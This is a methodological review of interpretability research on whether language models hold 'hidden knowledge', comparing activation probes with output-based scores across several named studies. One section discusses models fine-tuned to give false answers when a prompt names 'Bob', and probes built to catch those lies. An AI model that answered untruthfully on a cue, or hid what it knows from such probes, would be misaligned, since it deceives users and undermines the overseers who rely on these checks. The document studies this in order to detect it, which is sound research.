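A probe can score well on facts that a model fails to produce, which suggests that the model has information missing from its answers. One greedy completion can't establish this, because it doesn't show the probabilities that the model gives to other answers. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, scores the same candidate answers twice, once from the activations and once from the output probabilities. The paper says a model has hidden knowledge if the scores from the activations rank correct answers above incorrect ones more often than the output probabilities do.

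### Ranking the answers to one question

Their measure, $K$, is the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For a question $q$ with correct answers $A$ and plausible wrong answers $W$,

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbb{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,w)]$$

where $S$ is the scoring method. A tie counts as a failure. $K$ is 1 if every correct answer beats every wrong one. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a method that uses its activations gets a higher average $K$ than every method that uses only its output probabilities, by more than chance would explain.

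The researchers illustrate this with the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Using Gemma 2 9B, they scored six answers to the question of which company makes the bus. Two are correct and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Same, adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
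| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.625** | **1** |

When answers are scored by the probability of generating them, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so $K$ is 3/8. Adjusting for length puts "BMW Group" ahead of "Volvo" and lowers $K$ to 2/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so $K$ is 5/8. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs.

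The probe's scores estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The highest is only 0.465, so the probe would reject all six answers at the usual threshold of 0.5. A $K$ of 1 therefore means that the probe can pick the right answers from this list, not that it would accept any of them individually.

Rounding may have caused the tie. The values 0.980, 0.941 and 0.926 are all multiples of 1/256, rounded to three decimal places, and 1/256 is the spacing of numbers just below 1 in a 16-bit format that language models often use. Three unrelated numbers would all match such multiples only about 2% of the time. If the researchers computed P(True) in that format, small differences between confidently accepted answers would have disappeared, and every tie this created would have counted against P(True).

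$K$ compares only answers to the same question, while an AUC pooled over questions also compares answers to different questions. A probe can therefore rank every right answer above the wrong answers to the same question and still have a pooled AUC below 1, as with the minimal pairs about the Sun, Paris and gold.

The pooled AUC can also overstate how well a probe reads facts. When the candidates are the model's own answers, a probe can score well on it by detecting only how familiar the subject is. Detecting familiarity does not raise $K$, so $K$ is a better measure of whether a probe reads the fact itself.

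### 1,000 answers to each question

The full study used about 1,700 test questions and the chat versions of three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collected one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples at a temperature of 1. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among them, so they added it by hand. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions whose sampled answers were all correct, since those had no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to rank.

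The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best output-based method for every combination of the three models and four relations. The average relative difference was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. A rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be a 40% difference.

P(True) was always the best output-based method. The probability of generating an answer is a weak baseline in this test, because the model tends to generate the wrong candidates and almost never generates the hand-added reference answers. The 40% figure is more impressive because it is measured against P(True), which does not have this disadvantage.

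However, the comparison gave the probe an advantage, because the researchers trained it on 2,000 questions, while P(True) came from a single prompt with no training. Their definition also requires the probe to beat every possible output-based method, but they tried only three. A different prompt, or one with solved examples, might have narrowed the gap.

The probe may also have learned to prefer tidy, database-style names. Every correct answer in its training data matched the wording of the reference database, while the wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature. The reference answers that the researchers added by hand came from the same database, so the probe could favor them for their wording. A classifier given only the text of the question and answer would show how much this matters, but the study does not include one.

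In 7.2% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct and the model assigned the reference answer a probability below 0.01, yet the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. For the questions about spouses, the models gave roughly 200 different answers per question on average, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. But questions with only a few wrong answers would be easier to get right by chance, and if the probe tended to rank database-style names higher, that would help it on all the questions.

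The probe was less useful for improving answers. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions, averaged over the three models. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest generation probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the sampled answers, choosing by probe score was right 32.0% of the time. Much of the apparent hidden knowledge can therefore help only if someone else supplies the answer. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained the least from using the probe to choose among its own samples, with accuracy rising from 22.7% to 23.7%.

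### A model that always answers YES

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* argues that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. Its main experiment asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. A single edit, usually adding or removing a negation, had made the other half invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

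A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training data. But the logit margin, the model's output score for YES minus its score for NO, gave an AUC of 0.887 without a probe. The model scored YES above NO for every conclusion, usually by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so these differences never changed the answer.

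A model that must choose between the two words says YES whenever the margin is above zero. The researchers moved that threshold to about 2.93, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. They fitted the threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. An accuracy of 81% is about as high as the margin allows, since an AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a best accuracy of about 80% if the margins are normally distributed with equal spread. The probe was right 89.8% of the time, so moving the threshold closed more than three quarters of the gap between the model's accuracy and the probe's.

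Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved almost to zero and accuracy rose to 82%. The order of the conclusions stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The examples seem mainly to have corrected the model's bias towards YES rather than improved its logic.

The paper distinguishes three regimes in which a model's answers are no better than chance.

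| Regime | AUC of the logit margin | AUC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealment | Near 0.5 | High | Only access to the activations |
| Absence | Low | About as low | Nothing, since the probe finds no more than the margin does |

Qwen3-0.6B shows mostly miscalibration and some concealment, because the probe's AUC is 0.076 higher than the margin's. Larger models from the same family show very little concealment.

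| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model on free answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. A researcher who counted only correct responses would have found a large gap between the probe and the model's behaviour, much of it caused by formatting.

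A second task shows that the method can also find nothing. The 0.6B model read a list of moves on a grid and judged a statement about the final position. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which the paper counts as absence. With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than the gap on the logic task, even though the model was much worse at the grid task.

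### What carries over to factual recall

The premises in the logic task and the list of moves in the grid task contain everything the model needs to work out the answer, so it doesn't have to recall any facts. When a question does require recall, the model may never have learned the fact, or may have stored it in a form that only some prompts retrieve. The finding that the margin captures nearly everything in an 8B model may therefore not hold for facts about obscure record labels.

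The threshold result applies to any study that compares a probe's AUC with the accuracy of a model's answers. Only accuracy depends on the threshold, so a bias towards one answer can lower accuracy without lowering AUC, and the gap will look like knowledge that the model does not state. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer order in which the answers were meaningful words, the size of this bias had a rank correlation of −0.93 with accuracy.

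But a shifted threshold can't explain the 40% gap in $K$, because moving a threshold changes which answers the model accepts, not their order. P(True) rises whenever the logit margin rises, so the two rank answers identically, apart from rounding. Gekhman and colleagues had therefore, in effect, already compared their probe with a logit margin, and the probe still scored higher. The claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output scores is well supported for the logic task but too broad for their study.

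The choice of answer labels is a more serious worry. The P(True) prompt in *Inside-Out* asked for the letter A or B instead of a word. When the logic prompt used arbitrary letters, with "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one version. The model had the information but attached it to the wrong letter, and changing the threshold can't fix that. In *Inside-Out*, A stood for "correct", which is more natural, so a complete reversal is unlikely. But if the letters made the margin noisier, P(True) would underestimate what the outputs contain, and the measured gap would be too large.

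The grid task gives some support to the other side. The probe had its largest advantage over the margin when the model could only partly solve the problem. The model probably also knows many obscure facts only partly, so some gap for such facts is plausible. A researcher could estimate it better by repeating the 2025 study with YES and NO as the answers, solved examples in the prompt, logit margins at full precision and a text-only baseline.

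### When probes and answers disagree

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked why probes and model outputs disagree. They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions, science exam questions and short factual claims. The probe was more accurate than the model's answer probabilities in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 20.6 points.

"Cognitive Dissonance" (Liu et al., 2023) sorts disagreements between a probe and a model's outputs by how confident each is. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the outputs are accurate on different questions. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong, though the paper uses the word without implying anything about intentions. Deception was rare except on the factual claims, where the probe also made many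 errors.

The probe's confidence matched its accuracy much better than the outputs' confidence matched theirs, which explains a good part of the probe's advantage. But the outputs also contained information that the probe lacked. A weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of the six comparisons. On science questions, for example, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%. So it is misleading to treat the probe as a readout of the model's actual knowledge and the output as a distorted copy.

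Liu and colleagues also tested how much the probe gained from being trained. They fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs and compared its new outputs with a probe on the original model. Fine-tuning more than closed the gap on two of the three datasets, making the outputs more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 points on the factual claims. On the yes-or-no questions, the probe was 1.7 points more accurate. Fine-tuning changes the model, so this is not a perfect control, but comparing a trained probe with an untrained prompt clearly gives the probe an advantage.

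Threshold bias may explain part of the result for factual claims, where GPT-J's outputs were right 50.4% of the time and the probe was right 71.0% of the time. A model that nearly always gave the same answer would also score close to 50%. The researchers used one prompt per dataset and suspected that a better prompt would change the results, especially for factual claims.

More recent work found that models have little hidden knowledge on factual multiple-choice exams. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained linear probes to predict the correct option from the activation just before a model answers. For Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' accuracy on five benchmarks that mainly test knowledge ranged from 0.6 points below the model's to 3.4 points above it. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions,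 the probes were about 20 points more accurate than the models.

These results may differ from those of *Inside-Out* for several reasons. Exam questions cover better-known facts than the names of spouses and record labels. Examiners wrote the wrong options, while the wrong candidates in *Inside-Out* were the model's own mistakes. Accuracy on four options is also a cruder measure than $K$. But if activations generally contained much more factual knowledge than outputs, at least one of the five benchmarks should have shown a larger gain.

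The large gains elsewhere may come from learning a dataset's conventions. On BBQ, a test of social bias, "undetermined" is the right option for about half of the questions. Llama chose it 13 to 27% of the time and the probe 38 to 51%. A probe trained on BBQ can learn that this option is often right, but a model given one question at a time can't. Park and colleagues instead suggest that models override their knowledge to give a definite answer. Solved examples in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations, since they would show the model the same convention.

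Ye and colleagues also argue that models encode rare facts they fail to express, based on the linear-probe score of 84 and the accuracy of 54% for OLMo 2 7B. They acknowledge that the two numbers are on different scales and can't be subtracted, so they compare ranks instead. OLMo 2 7B on rare facts ranked 9th of 24 conditions by probe score and 23rd by accuracy. But the 32B model on frequently mentioned entities ranked first by accuracy and last by probe score. The same reasoning would lead to the odd conclusion that this model expresses more than it encodes, so differences in rank are poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

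For the 7B model, the linear probe scored 80 and 83 on material from the training data, but only 61 and 64 on two sets of questions about events after the model's release. The probe's score evidently depends on what the model has had a chance to learn. But the researchers had removed every question about later events that any of their models answered correctly, which may have made the remaining questions unusually hard.

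### Models trained to give wrong answers

In all of these studies, the researchers had to infer what the model knew. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* avoids this problem by training models to give wrong answers on cue. In this study, the researchers fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and, when it mentioned "Bob", to make a systematic error, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

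They then trained probes only on Alice's examples. Such a probe could learn either whether the statement is true or what the model is about to answer, because the two match on Alice's examples and differ only on Bob's. On Bob's examples, probes on middle layers mostly continued to track the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the AUC difference between truthful and untruthful contexts.

A harder test trained probes on easy questions about Alice and tested them on hard questions about Bob. The model's untruthful behaviour corresponded to an average AUC of 0.53, and the truthful ceiling was 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of that gap. It used two activations per question, one after appending the true answer token and one after appending the false one. With a single activation, logistic regression recovered 68% of the gap and a difference-in-means probe recovered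 69%.

This result is the clearest evidence that a probe can read an answer that the model does not give. A threshold can't explain it, because the model's outputs in Bob's contexts follow a different rule, not a biased version of the correct one. But training may have made the correct answer unusually easy for a probe to find. Each model still had to answer correctly in Alice's contexts, so training may have favored computing the correct answer first and then selecting which rule to apply. A model that learned to give false answers in every context might not retain a signal for the correct answer.

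The choice of layer also mattered. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's examples sometimes predicted Bob's answers instead of the truth. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe got at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance. Choosing a layer by its score on truthful examples alone could easily have produced a probe that predicted what the model would say, and such a probe would be useless for catching a false answer.

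### Error detection and its baselines

Many studies let a model write its own answer and train a probe to detect whether it is correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tried this with conclusions that the models wrote. A classifier using ten simple features of the answer's text, such as its length and whether it was complete, matched or beat the probes. When two stronger language models judged correctness, this classifier scored 0.947 on new structures for the 4B model, compared with 0.818 for the probe on its activations. Under a more lenient standard, the scores were 0.970 and 0.837.

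The reason was that these models usually failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone could spot by reading the text. Labeling correctness by matching keywords made the problem worse, because the labels then depended on the wording, and probes appeared to find a signal that held up even in tests on new structures. The activations may still contain information about correctness, but a probe has to predict it better than the visible text alone can before its score is evidence of anything hidden.

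*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem when using a probe to choose among four answers to a question. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe chose correctly 34 times, while random choice would be expected to get 23. But the grader could not parse at least one answer to 34 of the 39 questions, and for 26 questions every answer it could parse was correct, so the probe only had to avoid the unparseable ones. After resampling so that every answer could be parsed, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions, and a selector using only surface features was right on 24. The sample is too small to tell whether the probe is better than the selector.

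The text does not always explain a probe's success. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained error-detection probes on 7,227 answers to trivia questions and reports that surface properties of the text do not account for the results. Short trivia answers probably contain fewer clues to their correctness than long conclusions do, since a wrong name looks much like a right one. The study also sampled 20 responses to each question to estimate whether the model knew the answer, and used this to check that the probe detected more than whether a question was easy.

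Another useful baseline is a probe trained on a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly, using activations from that model and from others of similar size. On the full test sets, probes trained on another model's activations usually predicted the first model's success about as well as probes trained on its own. The probes could therefore have been detecting which questions are easy for language models in general.

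Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, for all three models and all three datasets, but no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which is consistent with the model retrieving something from its own memory.

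That 5% probably overstates the advantage. On these questions, the first model fails whenever the other succeeds, so any information in the other model's activations about its own success would mislead a probe predicting the first model's success. The gap is still evidence that some models have private information, because shared difficulty alone would not produce it. These probes predict success from the question and do not judge particular answers, but a similar control would suit *Inside-Out*. Probes on Llama and Mistral could rank Gemma's candidate answers to test how much of Gemma's supposedly hidden knowledge is also available in those models.

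A probe may also detect an error without predicting its consequences. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted errors with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model variants. The four variants that answered without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in their text. The same probes scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at predicting whether the error would lead the model to a wrong answer on a problem it otherwise got right.

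Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing but not saying. "Knowing" is reasonable, but their test of what the outputs contain was limited because the six output measures they compared with the probe describe uncertainty about the generated words. None is a logit margin on a direct question about whether an earlier step was wrong. The probe's poor prediction of failure is also limited evidence, because they trained it to detect planted errors. Training a probe to predict failure might have revealed a different signal in the same activations.

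### Memorised facts that a probe cannot read

A model can also memorise a fact that a probe can't find. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as the person's birth city, university and employer. The researchers knew exactly what the models had read, which is impossible to establish for most commercial models.

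In the simplest version, each person had one biography, and the facts always came in the same order. The models memorised these texts almost perfectly, correctly predicting the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Average accuracy was 9.7%, and most of that came from birth dates, which always came right after the name.

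Probes that read a fact's value from the activations explained the failure. A nearly linear probe for the employer was at chance right after the person's name. Its accuracy stayed at about 2% through most of the biography, then jumped to nearly 100% at the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to produce the employer from the preceding facts, not from the name alone.

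Accuracy on the questions rose from 9.7% to 96.6% when the training text included five biographies of each person, with the facts worded and ordered differently in each. Probes could then recover nearly all six facts at the first position tested, before the biography had stated any of them. Adding another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each also raised accuracy for people with only one biography, from 4.4% to 86.8%.

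A low probe score may therefore mean only that the fact is missing from the activation the researcher chose, in the context the researcher supplied, and not from the whole model. A behavioural test has the same weakness. The model in the simplest version would pass if prompted with the start of the biography but fail if asked a plain question. In the terms used for the logic task, the probe and the logit margin could both indicate that a fact is absent even though the model would produce it almost every time in the right context.

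Allen-Zhu and Li did not test truth probes, which might do better because the name and the employer together could be enough for the model to recognise the match. To find out, a researcher could use their biographies to train one model on single biographies and another on varied ones, then test a truth probe on minimal pairs about the same people. Both models would have memorised every fact, so any difference in AUC would have to come from how they stored the facts or how easily they could retrieve them.
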